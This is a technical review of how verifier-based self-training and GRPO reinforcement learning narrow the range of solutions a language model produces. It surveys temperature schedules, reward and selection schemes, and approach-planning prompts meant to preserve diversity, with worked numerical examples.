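# Training objectives and sampling schemes that reward solution diversity

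## How a round of self-improvement works and why solutions narrow

A language model can learn from its own answers to problems where a program can check the result, such as competition mathematics, coding exercises or formal proofs. The model attempts each problem several times, the program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The improved model then repeats the process. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a problem. The checking program is the verifier, and one cycle of sampling, checking and training is a round.

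Self-improvement often raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt while narrowing its solutions to a few approaches, which researchers call diversity collapse. When accuracy rises and diversity falls over repeated rounds of fine-tuning, the combination is also called self-improvement reversal. Later rounds train only on the model's own output, so the loss of diversity can limit how many rounds are worth running. Several methods try to prevent this loss by changing how the model samples, which correct solutions enter training, or how much reward each one earns. Most experiments on these methods use open models of about 1 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and formal proof, so they are weak evidence about much larger systems.

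In this literature, an approach is the method a solution uses, so ten paraphrases of the same solution count as one approach. Suppose ten people at a party all shake hands with one another, and the problem is to count the handshakes. One solution multiplies 10 by 9 and halves the product. Another counts the new handshakes as guests arrive one at a time, adding 1 + 2 + … + 9. These are different approaches, but both give 45, so a verifier that compares final answers treats them alike.

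### Sampling, checking and imitating

The simpler form of a round is rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which samples responses from the model and trains it to imitate the correct ones. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of loop to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave the model a few examples with written-out reasoning, then had it generate one line of reasoning and an answer for every training problem. They discarded the reasoning that led to wrong answers, fine-tuned on the rest, and repeated the process with the new model until performance levelled off. To avoid overfitting, they started each round's fine-tuning from the original pretrained model, using the newest data, instead of continuing from the last round's weights.

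A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training set under this recipe, so improvement stops once the model stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this with a method they called rationalization. They showed the model the right answer as a hint, collected the reasoning it then wrote, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. This method only works for problems with known answers.

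STaR took one response per problem, generated by always choosing the model's most likely next word, so there was no variety among responses to the same problem. Later work draws many responses per problem. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 100 responses to each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used independent sampling, in which the model produces every response separately from the same prompt (papers often call this "IID sampling"). LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave an average of 53.3 correct solutions per question, but only 5.25 distinct ones. Even that count overstates the variety, because they treated two solutions as distinct whenever their lists of equations differed, even if one had 3 + 4 = 7 and the other had 4 + 3 = 7.

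Their 33-billion-parameter model gave 88.7 correct solutions per question but only 2.78 distinct ones. RFT raised the smaller model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, while the larger model's barely changed, from 54.6% to 54.5%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that how much RFT helps depends more on the number of distinct solutions than on the number of samples. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate this effect, because the larger model also had less left to learn from easy word problems. But they also found that, with the same model, training on all 100 samples with duplicates left in gave about the same results as training on one copy of each distinct solution.

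### Reinforcement with a group comparison

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier assigns each response a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. This is closely related to RFT. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that imitating only the correct responses approximates a policy gradient, the standard rule for shifting probability toward rewarded behaviour. The RLVR algorithms discussed here also make incorrect responses less likely.

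Most of the work on diversity starts from one such algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to predict how much reward to expect on a problem. GRPO estimates this from the policy's own attempts. For each problem the policy draws a group of G responses, the verifier assigns rewards r_1 to r_G, and every response gets an advantage:

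A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes every token of a response more likely, a negative one makes every token less likely, and its size determines how strongly. In a group of eight responses with two correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With seven correct, each correct response gets only +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. A correct response to a hard problem therefore gets more weight than a correct response to an easy one. However, all correct responses in a group get the same advantage, whether they repeat one approach or use several.

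A round of RFT typically covers the whole training set, while a round of GRPO covers a batch of problems and is repeated many times. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as repeating until the gains become negligible. Fresh samples matter in both methods. *DeepSeekMath* compared ordinary RFT, which used data from the starting model, with a version that kept sampling from the model as it trained. The two did about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later. However, when samples come from the current model, an approach it has stopped producing is no longer available for training.

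### What a round needs from its samples

The usual measure of what a model can find by repeated trying is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.02 on each attempt, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, its pass@8 is 15% and its pass@64 is 73%. Evaluators compute an unbiased estimate of pass@k for each problem from more than k responses, then average the estimates over a set of problems. Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a large number of attempts.

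Average pass@1 can hide large differences between models. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same pass@1, 50%, as a model that always solves one and never solves the other. At k = 8, the first model scores 99.6% and the second still scores 50%.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) report a similar pattern in formal proof. They started with a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. They trained it with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others, with up to 512 attempts each. Training substantially improved pass@1 through pass@16, but the gain shrank with more attempts, and at the largest budgets the model did worse than before training. Researchers call this sharpening, where solutions the model could already find become more frequent and no new ones appear.

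Pass@k also matters for the next round, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when a policy never succeeds within a group. If all responses are wrong, or all are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the gradient vanishes. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derived exactly how the update depends on the number of correct responses. With c correct responses out of G, the update on a problem is a contrast between the correct and incorrect responses, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(c(G−c))/G. This factor is zero when all responses are correct or all are wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half are correct.

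A group of G responses is unanimous, meaning all correct or all incorrect, with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the chance that each response is correct. For groups of eight, this is less than 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so provide no learning signal. This share depends on the model used to measure the solve rates, and it changes during training. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* (2025) that the share of problems with only correct responses kept rising as they trained their 32-billion-parameter model.

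Their remedy, dynamic sampling, discards unanimous groups and draws more problems until the batch is full of mixed ones. Added as the last of several changes to GRPO, it raised their model's score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, from 42% to 50%. Dynamic sampling does not fully solve the problem of unanimous groups when the problems are hard, although *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats it as a solution whose drawback is the discarded responses. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that a fixed group size almost guarantees that difficult problems drop out, which tilts training toward problems of medium difficulty. Continuing to sample a hard problem until it yields both a success and a failure can also take many responses. If the model succeeds with probability p, a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the average at 1/(p(1−p))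 − 1, which is about 10 responses when p = 0.1 and about 100 when p = 0.01.

Strictly, GRPO needs only variety in outcomes, and variety in approach is one way to get it. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, observe that independent responses are often surface variations on one strategy and tend to succeed or fail together. The link between approach and outcome is loose, since two attempts at the same method can differ by an arithmetic slip, and eight different methods that all work still give no gradient. It is strongest on hard problems, where the favoured approach fails and a single attempt at another may supply the only success. RFT depends on variety more directly because it trains the model only on solutions that appeared in the sample.

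### Approaches lost to finite sampling

Approaches can disappear even when the training algorithm works correctly, because a finite set of samples can miss them. If a model has a 2% chance of using a particular correct approach on a problem, the chance that eight independent samples all miss it is 0.98^8, or about 85%. With 64 samples the chance is still 27%, and a 95% chance of seeing the approach at least once requires about 150.

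Now suppose that all eight samples are correct and that training reproduces their proportions exactly. The rare approach falls to zero in 85% of cases and rises to one eighth or more in the other 15%. Its average share over many trials is still 2%, so the sampling isn't biased against it. But an approach that falls to zero stays there, and one that rises to an eighth can still be lost in a later round, so after enough rounds only one approach remains.

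Solutions can narrow even when the correct approaches start out equally likely. With two such approaches, eight samples split four and four only 27% of the time, and otherwise the training data favours one of them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which every draw adds more balls of the colour drawn, so a colour drawn more often early on becomes more likely to be drawn later. In a small simulated environment, they started GRPO with equal probabilities on all correct outputs, and it still settled on an arbitrary one.

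In practice, fine-tuning narrows solutions less than the arithmetic suggests. The model does not copy its sample exactly, and an approach missing from the samples for one problem may appear in those for many others and carry over. STaR further limits the loss by starting each round from the original weights, which retain whatever the pretrained model could do. An approach that suits only a few problems is less protected, because few other problems can supply examples of it.

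### Approaches lost to the gradient

The second cause would operate even with unlimited samples. In the handshake example, a policy might choose A (the halved product) with probability 0.6, B (the running sum) with probability 0.1, and C (the product without the halving) with probability 0.3. A and B are correct and earn 1, while C gives the wrong answer, 90, and earns 0. The expected reward J is therefore 0.7.

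Let the choice be a softmax, which means that each option has an adjustable score, its logit, and a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The policy gradient then changes each logit in proportion to p(r − J), where p is the option's probability and r its reward:

- A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18
- B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03
- C: 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.21

Both correct options earn the same reward, 0.3 above the average, but A's logit rises six times as much because the policy chooses A six times as often and each choice adds to the update. The table compares the probabilities after one full step of this size with those from an ideal alternative, in which the trainer deletes the wrong responses and refits the policy exactly to the rest.

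| | Start | One gradient step | Exact filtering and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.857 |
| B (correct) | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.143 |
| C (wrong) | 0.300 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Odds of A to B | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, but B becomes less likely even though it is correct. B's logit went up, but A's went up more, and the probabilities must sum to one. Applying the same rule in small steps until accuracy reaches 99% makes A about 33 times as likely as B and leaves B at roughly 3%. Groups of eight samples will then miss B nearly four times in five, and the first cause takes over from the second. GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales all three updates by the same factor, so it changes none of this.

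Exact filtering, by contrast, divides the probability of every correct solution by the same number, the total probability of being correct. The odds between A and B stay at six to one, and B's probability rises, so selecting for correctness does not by itself narrow the range of solutions. RFT comes close to exact filtering only when it has many samples and fits them well. It also does not correct an existing imbalance, since A supplies six training examples for every one of B. Lochab and colleagues mention LAD, a reinforcement-learning method that also aims to keep these proportions.

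They also give the general form of the gradient effect. For two correct solutions, the expected change in their log odds is proportional to the gap between their probabilities, so the more probable solution gains faster as the gap grows. The objective doesn't counteract this, because expected reward is at its maximum for any policy that puts all its probability on correct answers, whether on one of them or evenly on all. Which of these policies results depends on the training dynamics. Lochab and colleagues call the loss of a solution irreversible once its probability falls well below one over the group size, since the policy then hardly ever samples it.

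"Irreversible" is too strong for a real language model. The derivation gives every solution its own logit, but a language model shares its parameters among all solutions to all problems, so training on one problem can revive an approach on another. The update toward correct solutions also shrinks as a problem becomes easy, and is zero when a group contains no failures. Results from full-scale training do support the direction of the effect. He et al. measured a preference for already likely proofs, which they call rank bias, though they attribute it to the optimizer rather than the objective. *DAPO* reports nearly identical responses within some groups in its first GRPO runs.

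This narrowing does no harm on the handshake problem itself, because pass@k on a single problem depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, and that total went up. The harm appears on other problems. Suppose that each arriving guest shakes hands with at most three of those already there. The halved product no longer works, but the running sum still does and gives 24. A policy that has almost stopped using the running sum will need many attempts to produce it, and the attempts in every group may all agree on a wrong answer.

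### Where a scheme can intervene

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts existing remedies by technique: penalties that keep the policy's word choices spread out, objectives that target pass@k directly, and changes to the data or the training setup. The first of these has a known gap, which Lochab and colleagues point out: a model can remain uncertain about its next word and still arrive at the same few solutions. Sorted by their place in the round, the openings are these:

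- Sampling. The temperature, which sets how much randomness enters each word choice, and the prompt both affect which approaches turn up at all.
- Selection. In RFT the trainer decides which correct solutions to keep and how many copies of each. A rare approach can get the same weight as a common one, provided that it is in the sample.
- Reward. An RLVR objective can pay for at least one success in k attempts, or pay more for correct solutions that are unlikely or distinct, and so counter the gradient's preference for the leader.
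- Measurement. Pass@k at large k, together with counts of distinct approaches, can reveal narrowing that single-attempt accuracy hides, in time to change the next round.

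## Setting the sampling temperature

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The temperature T divides the logits before the softmax:

P(v) = exp(h_v / T) / Σ_u exp(h_u / T)

Here h_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Any other temperature raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. Odds of 9 to 1 become 9^(1/1.5), or about 4.3 to 1, at T = 1.5, and 9^(1/0.7), or about 23 to 1, at T = 0.7.

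Suppose this one choice decides which of two approaches a solution takes. The less likely approach then appears in 4% of responses at T = 0.7, 10% at T = 1 and 19% at T = 1.5. A group of eight responses contains it at least once 29% of the time at T = 0.7, 57% at T = 1 and 81% at T = 1.5. Raising T requires no extra samples, so it is the obvious first thing to try.

T applies to every token, so raising it also makes errors more likely where only one continuation makes sense. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and, at T = 1, each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an error that ruins the solution. The model then finishes without such an error 61% of the time. At T = 1.5, the odds against an error at each token drop from 999:1 to about 100:1, and the model finishes without one less than 1% of the time. Real models recover from some errors, but a modest rise in T can still lead to incoherent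 text.

The temperature at which accuracy collapses differs between models. In *POLARIS*, a 2025 training recipe, An, Xie and colleagues measured the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on the AIME 2024 exam. Accuracy was stable between T = 0.6 and 1.4, fell slightly up to 1.55, and had collapsed by 1.7. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they chose a starting temperature of only 0.7.

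### One fixed temperature

The simplest scheme keeps T fixed at a higher value throughout training. In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO for 200 steps at each of three fixed temperatures, then tested the resulting models at T = 1. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@8 rose from 57.8% before training to 60.8% after training at T = 0.9, 61.1% at 1.2 and 62.1% at 1.5. Pass@1 varied little with training temperature (42.0%, 41.6% and 42.6%, respectively).

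Pass@8 changes in the expected direction, but the change is tiny. The five-benchmark average differs by only 1.3 points between the lowest and highest temperature, which is as much as solving two more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 would add.

There is also evidence that a higher fixed T doesn't stop the narrowing. In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO at different temperatures and tracked the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell steadily at every temperature. A higher temperature makes the samples at a given step more varied, but the update can still concentrate the model's probability on fewer tokens.

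### Resetting the temperature each round

The best temperature may change as the model changes. In *B-STaR* (December 2024), Zeng, Huang and colleagues built a scheme on this idea. They first ran nine rounds of RFT with Mistral-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, sampling 32 responses per problem at a constant T = 1. The variety of equations in correct solutions fell sharply. Pass@32 rose at first, then fell back close to the level of a model trained only on the original dataset.

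B-STaR chooses new settings before each round by maximizing a balance score, averaged over problems:

balance score = min(n′/n*, 1) × n′/n

For each problem, the score is min(n′/n*, 1) × n′/n, where n is the number of responses the trainer keeps, n′ is the number of distinct correct responses among them, and n* is the target for n′. If n* is 8, keeping two distinct correct responses scores 2/8 × 1 = 0.25. Keeping 64 responses, of which 16 are correct and distinct, also scores 1 × 16/64 = 0.25, while keeping ten, of which eight are correct and distinct, scores 0.8. When only a verifier filters the responses, every response kept is correct, so the score mostly measures whether each problem has enough distinct solutions.

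Before each round, the trainer computes the score on 600 training problems under different settings, adopts the best ones, and only then samples the full set. Zeng and colleagues adjusted T together with a cutoff on the scores of a second model, which graded the reasoning steps. The cutoff moved once, after the first round. The temperature moved more:

| Round | Temperature | Balance score |
|---|---|---|
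| 1 | 0.5 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.538 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.589 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.621 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.646 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.660 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.673 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.678 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.679 |

In the early rounds, correct answers were scarce, and sampling at a low temperature produced more of them. In later rounds, the problem was a lack of variety. By the last round, the score had almost stopped rising.

B-STaR reached 27.8% pass@1 and 67.2% pass@32 on MATH, against 23.2% and 62.6% for the same kind of training with fixed settings. Adjusting only the temperature gave 25.0% pass@1, less than half of the gain. On the easier GSM8K problems, it gave most of the gain, reaching 53.1%, against 46.8% with fixed settings and 53.8% with full B-STaR. Zeng and colleagues report that B-STaR beat the best fixed settings from a grid search. But with the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, its lead over the best competing method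 shrank to 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH.

Temperature has another effect in RFT, because the model learns to imitate the sampler's output. If the two approaches in the earlier 9 to 1 example are both correct and training reproduces the sampled proportions exactly, one round at T = 0.7 changes the model's own ratio to 23 to 1, and a second round changes it to 89 to 1. Two rounds at T = 1.5 change it to 2.7 to 1 instead. Repeatedly sampling below T = 1 therefore narrows the model even when nothing else does. Real fine-tuning is less exact, and removing duplicates weakens the effect.

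### Raising the temperature by stages, or learning it

An and colleagues use a similar schedule in reinforcement learning. They test a range of temperatures on the starting model and begin training at the one where accuracy starts to decline. After each stage, they test higher temperatures and pick the one that restores the diversity the samples had before. They try temperatures 0.05 apart if entropy fell only slightly during the stage, and space them more widely otherwise. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.1 in its three stages, and their 4-billion-parameter model at 1.4, 1.45 and 1.5.

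The 4-billion-parameter model scored 81.2% on AIME 2024, but this is weak evidence about the effect of temperature because the recipe also filtered the training problems by difficulty and lengthened responses at test time. An and colleagues compared rising temperatures with a constant one and found that the rising schedule trained better, but they report this only as curves.

Dang and colleagues got a different answer. Their method, TAMPO, learns the temperature during training from ten candidates between 0.6 and 1.5:

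1. The policy samples a group of responses at the current temperature, and GRPO computes their advantages as usual.
2. For each response, the trainer calculates how likely it would have been at each of the ten temperatures.
3. A response with a positive advantage adds credit to the temperatures that make it likely. One with a negative advantage takes credit away.
4. A running average of the credits determines how often each temperature comes up in later steps.

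This needs no extra responses. After a short warm-up at T = 1, the learned temperature settled near 1.3 and then drifted down, while the temperatures in B-STaR and Polaris rose. Dang and colleagues also tried raising the temperature steadily from 0.9 to 1.5. Its pass@1 (42.8%) was slightly better than that of any fixed temperature, but its pass@8 (59.7%) was the worst of all their trained models, which is the reverse of what a diversity scheme should do.

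Polaris and TAMPO probably disagree because they have different targets. Polaris holds the variety of the samples constant, so T has to rise as the model's output distribution narrows. TAMPO favours temperatures at which successful responses are likely, and does not reward variety directly. As a model improves, its successes increasingly follow its most probable tokens, and a lower T makes those tokens more likely.

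TAMPO scored 44.5% on pass@1 and 63.8% on pass@8, the best averages in the comparison. Its 1.7-point lead in pass@8 over a fixed temperature of 1.5 comes almost entirely from three problems, one on AIME 2024 and two on another competition set, AMC 2023. TAMPO also still needs tuning, because it is sensitive to its own settings. When the trainer always took the top-rated temperature instead of sampling among the good ones, pass@1 fell to 40.9%, lower than with any fixed temperature.

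Other work controls temperature more finely. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) uses a small policy to pick a temperature for each token based on the model's internal state. *TGRL* (2026) mixes low- and high-temperature responses to the same problem in one group, so they can be compared directly to test whether broader sampling raised the reward on that problem.

### Cooling within a response

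A solution usually commits to its approach early and then fills in the details. Annealing uses this by starting each response hot and cooling it as the text grows. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let it Calm*, call their version exploratory annealed decoding and set the temperature of token t to

T_t = max(1 + T_max − e^(t/d), T_min)

with T_max = 1.2. The number d controls the speed of cooling. It starts at 25 and grows by 5 with every training step, because responses tend to lengthen during training. At step 100, d is 525, so the temperature passes 1.0 at about token 96 and, for the smaller models, reaches its floor of 0.1 at about token 390. At the very start of training it hits the floor within 19 tokens, and almost everything after that is the model's top choice. Yang and colleagues keep the first few tokens at T = 1, since models often open with stock phrases.

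To test the idea behind the schedule, they branched responses at different points and found that branching from early tokens gave better majority-vote accuracy than branching from late ones. In training, they compared annealing with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Annealing gave higher pass@16, though its lead was smaller when they sampled 16 responses per problem than when they sampled fewer. Annealing also improved majority voting at most sample sizes on off-the-shelf Qwen2.5 models without further training.

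Yang and colleagues raised the temperature floor to 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model because it produced plausible but wrong solutions when the temperature fell too low. The model responses in their experiments were at most 3,072 tokens long. Reasoning models that write much longer responses, and often abandon one approach halfway for another, may need randomness later in the response than this schedule allows.

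### Steering towards a target entropy

The remaining kind of schedule sets a target entropy and adjusts T to reach it. The older way to keep entropy high is to add an entropy bonus to the reward, but the right size for the bonus is hard to find. In Wang and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small bonus raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 51.6% to 51.7%, while a bonus five times larger lowered it to 47.2%.

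SCOPE-RL starts from the finding that training on correct responses sampled at high temperature raises the model's entropy, while training on incorrect ones lowers it. This makes sense because sampling at high temperature produces more unlikely responses. Reinforcing the correct ones spreads probability out, while penalizing the incorrect ones shifts it back to the responses the model already favours. Raising the temperature for a whole group has both effects, which would explain why ordinary GRPO kept narrowing the distribution at every temperature.

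The method leaves the main GRPO samples alone and adds a small extra batch, 64 responses for every 4,096 ordinary ones. It trains only on the correct responses in that batch, and draws them at

T = 1 + H₀ − H, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2

where H is the current entropy and H₀ the target. With a target of 0.5, an entropy of 0.4 gives T = 1.1, and an entropy of 0.6 gives T = 0.9.

The average over the seven benchmarks rose to 54.8% with an entropy target of 0.5. Targets of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.0 gave 53.0%, 53.5% and 53.1%, so more entropy was not always better, but all four targets beat GRPO. Without the temperature adjustment, the extra correct samples did not raise the average, which was 51.3%, and entropy collapsed.

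The gains are less certain when the model gets many attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@1024 of 80.0% before training, 73.3% after GRPO and 86.7% after SCOPE-RL. SCOPE-RL's lead over the untrained model was only two problems, and at 512 attempts it was slightly behind the untrained model.

### Sampling from one distribution and updating another

Sampling at T = 1.5 and then updating the model as if the samples came from T = 1 gives rarer options extra weight. In the 9-to-1 example, the sampler picks the rarer option 19% of the time while the model gives it a probability of 10%, so that option gets nearly twice its usual influence. These discrepancies multiply over hundreds of tokens, and training can become unstable. Yang and colleagues show that the extra noise in the gradient is smallest at T = 1 and grows as T moves away from 1 in either direction.

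The standard correction weights each response by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the sampler, and caps this ratio. The rarer option would get a weight of 0.53. Yang and colleagues needed this correction for steady gains on worst@16, which measures the worst of 16 responses, though annealing raised pass@16 without it.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, needed to leave the correction out. When they applied it to their extra samples, in either of two forms, entropy fell again, because the correction removes the additional influence that SCOPE-RL is meant to give unlikely solutions. The two results are compatible because SCOPE-RL confines the mismatch to under 2% of its samples, while annealing changes all of them. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) proposes a way to control entropy without any mismatch.

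### New wording, same approach

Raising the sampling temperature may change only the wording of responses. If the odds of a model choosing one approach over another are 99 to 1, T = 1.2 reduces them only to 46 to 1, and a group of eight samples still misses the alternative 84% of the time. The same temperature also adds randomness to hundreds of choices between near-synonyms, so the responses look more varied but contain the same mistake. For this reason, Gurung and colleagues compare sampling at T = 1.5 with prompting for different strategies.

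Some measures used to set T reward differences in wording even when the solutions are the same. Polaris counts distinct sequences of four words, so ten paraphrases of one solution score well. B-STaR's count of distinct correct responses has a similar weakness if rewording a response makes it count as distinct. The number of different problems solved is harder to inflate, because rewording a failed approach seldom makes it work.

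### Choosing T from a sweep

A practitioner can choose T by sampling responses to a few hundred training problems at several temperatures, using the same group size as in training. The temperatures can then be compared by the share of correct responses and the number of problems with at least one correct response. The invented results below are for 600 problems with eight responses each.

| T | Correct responses | Problems solved at least once |
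|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 42% | 330 |
| 0.8 | 42% | 345 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 362 |
| 1.2 | 38% | 371 |
| 1.4 | 27% | 340 |

T = 0.6 and 0.8 are poor choices here, since T = 1.0 solves more problems at almost the same accuracy. T = 1.4 is worse on both counts. Raising T from 1.0 to 1.2 solves nine more problems but produces 144 fewer correct responses out of 4,800. For RFT, this is usually worthwhile if the lost responses are repeats on problems the model already solves. In GRPO, those nine problems would have given no gradient at T = 1.0. But a difference of nine problems in 600 could be chance, so it is worth repeating the sweep with fresh samples and using the lower temperature if the difference disappears.

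It also helps to look at which problems the model solves at each temperature. Deng and colleagues compare models by the sets of problems left unsolved after k attempts, and the same comparison works for temperatures. If the model solves noticeably different problems at T = 0.8 and T = 1.2, splitting the samples between them may beat any single setting.

The practitioner should run the sweep on problems outside the final test and repeat it during training. An and colleagues found that after 800 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was stable over a higher range of temperatures and began to decline at a higher temperature.

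## Asking for different approaches before sampling solutions

A trainer can have the model list several approaches to a problem and then write a separate solution for each. This varies the approach directly, instead of raising the temperature.

### Why independent samples repeat an approach

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, collected 469 competition problems, each with at least three approaches that led Qwen3-4B to the right answer when the prompt told it which one to use. They then had GPT-5.2 sort independently sampled correct solutions from other models by approach. Sixteen correct solutions from Qwen2.5-7B contained an average of 1.96 approaches before GRPO and 1.76 after. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the average fell from 2.30 to 1.79. The results suggest that small models can carry out approaches they rarely choose, but don't show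 that they can think of them unaided, because GPT-5.2 supplied the approaches given to Qwen3-4B.

One cause predates any training with a verifier. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the human ratings that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Raters prefer familiar text, so the reward learned from their ratings contains a bonus for typical wording, α log π_ref(y), where π_ref(y) is the pretrained model's probability of response y. Training against that reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the pretrained model, has the optimum

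π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Here r_true is the real quality of the response. Among equally good responses, the last factor cancels and the odds are raised to the power γ, just as they would be at a temperature of 1/γ. To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of responses rated equally correct. Raters still preferred the more typical one (α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the pretrained model). A verifier doesn't reward typicality, so this bias can't explain narrowing under RLVR. But self-training often starts from a model that has already been through preference training.

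Asking for a list of approaches avoids part of the problem because each item in a list depends on the items before it, unlike independent samples. The most likely list of four approaches contains four different ones.

Models also seem better at describing a range of options than at choosing randomly from it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models collapse to one answer when asked for a random draw, yet describe the correct distribution in a single call. In one case from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

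### Planning once, then solving several times

Gurung and colleagues use lists of approaches to build training data for competitive programming:

1. In one planning call, the model reads the problem and describes several approaches in prose, without code.
2. In a separate call for each approach, the model receives the problem and that approach, and writes out its reasoning and a complete program. The prompt tells it to reason as if it had found the approach itself.
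3. The trainer discards responses that mention the supplied approach, runs unit tests on the rest, and keeps the correct ones.
4. Fine-tuning pairs each response with the original problem, leaving the approach out.

The hidden approach works like the hints in STaR, except that the model proposes it, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance. Gurung and colleagues contrast this with two other hint-based methods from 2026. HDPO takes its hints from a 235-billion-parameter teacher model, and a method by RRV and colleagues uses human-written heuristics.

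Planning all the approaches in the same call is important because plans drawn separately can repeat each other, just as solutions can. Intent-Factored Generation, an earlier method that *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes, also separates planning from writing but draws each plan in its own call, at a temperature of 1.2.

Gurung and colleagues tried two kinds of planning prompt. One uses verbalized sampling, a method proposed by Zhang and colleagues in which the model lists options and estimates a probability for each. Originally, the options were complete answers, such as five jokes about coffee. *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting in creative writing, with larger gains for more capable models. Quality drops if the model has to give too many answers in one call, so large samples need several calls.

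Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling performed similarly to or slightly worse than a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request scored 92.8% on the paper's measure of coverage, against 87.2% for a similar prompt that also asked for probabilities. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for probabilities raised the score slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. The tests used simple questions with many answers, which are very different from programming problems.

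Verbalized sampling doesn't require two approaches to differ in any important way. GROOT, introduced by Gurung and colleagues, adds that requirement by having the model write a decision tree. The top-level branches are fundamentally different strategies, and the lower branches are choices within each one. For finding the k-th smallest number in a list, the example in their prompt has branches for sorting the whole list, keeping a heap of the smallest numbers seen so far, repeatedly partitioning the list, and searching over possible answers. The heap branch then splits on what the heap should hold. The model picks four paths from the root to a leaf that cover different strategies and have a good chance of success, and describes each as a self-contained approach. Any two paths differ in at least one decision that the model listed as important.

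### One problem worked through

One training problem has up to 200,000 trains, each running between two of at most 500 cities on a line. For each of up to 100,000 queries, the program must count the trains that stay within a given stretch of the line. The obvious solution checks every train for every query, which takes up to 20 billion steps. Without a plan, the model wrote this kind of solution and failed all eight attempts. With verbalized sampling, one in four solutions was correct, and with GROOT, three in four were.

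The model gave its four verbalized approaches probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 1.40. The approach at 0.95 failed and the one at 0.10 succeeded, so the numbers were useless as estimates of either frequency or success.

Two of GROOT's successful programs came from flawed plans. One plan gave the obvious solution, with a note that 20 billion operations would be too slow, and the program used a faster method instead. In the other plan, the model described its own approach as invalid. In both cases, the planning call may have helped by exposing a difficulty before the model wrote any code. Gurung and colleagues compare their methods only with independent samples that had no planning call. Reusing one plan for all four solutions would separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of having different plans.

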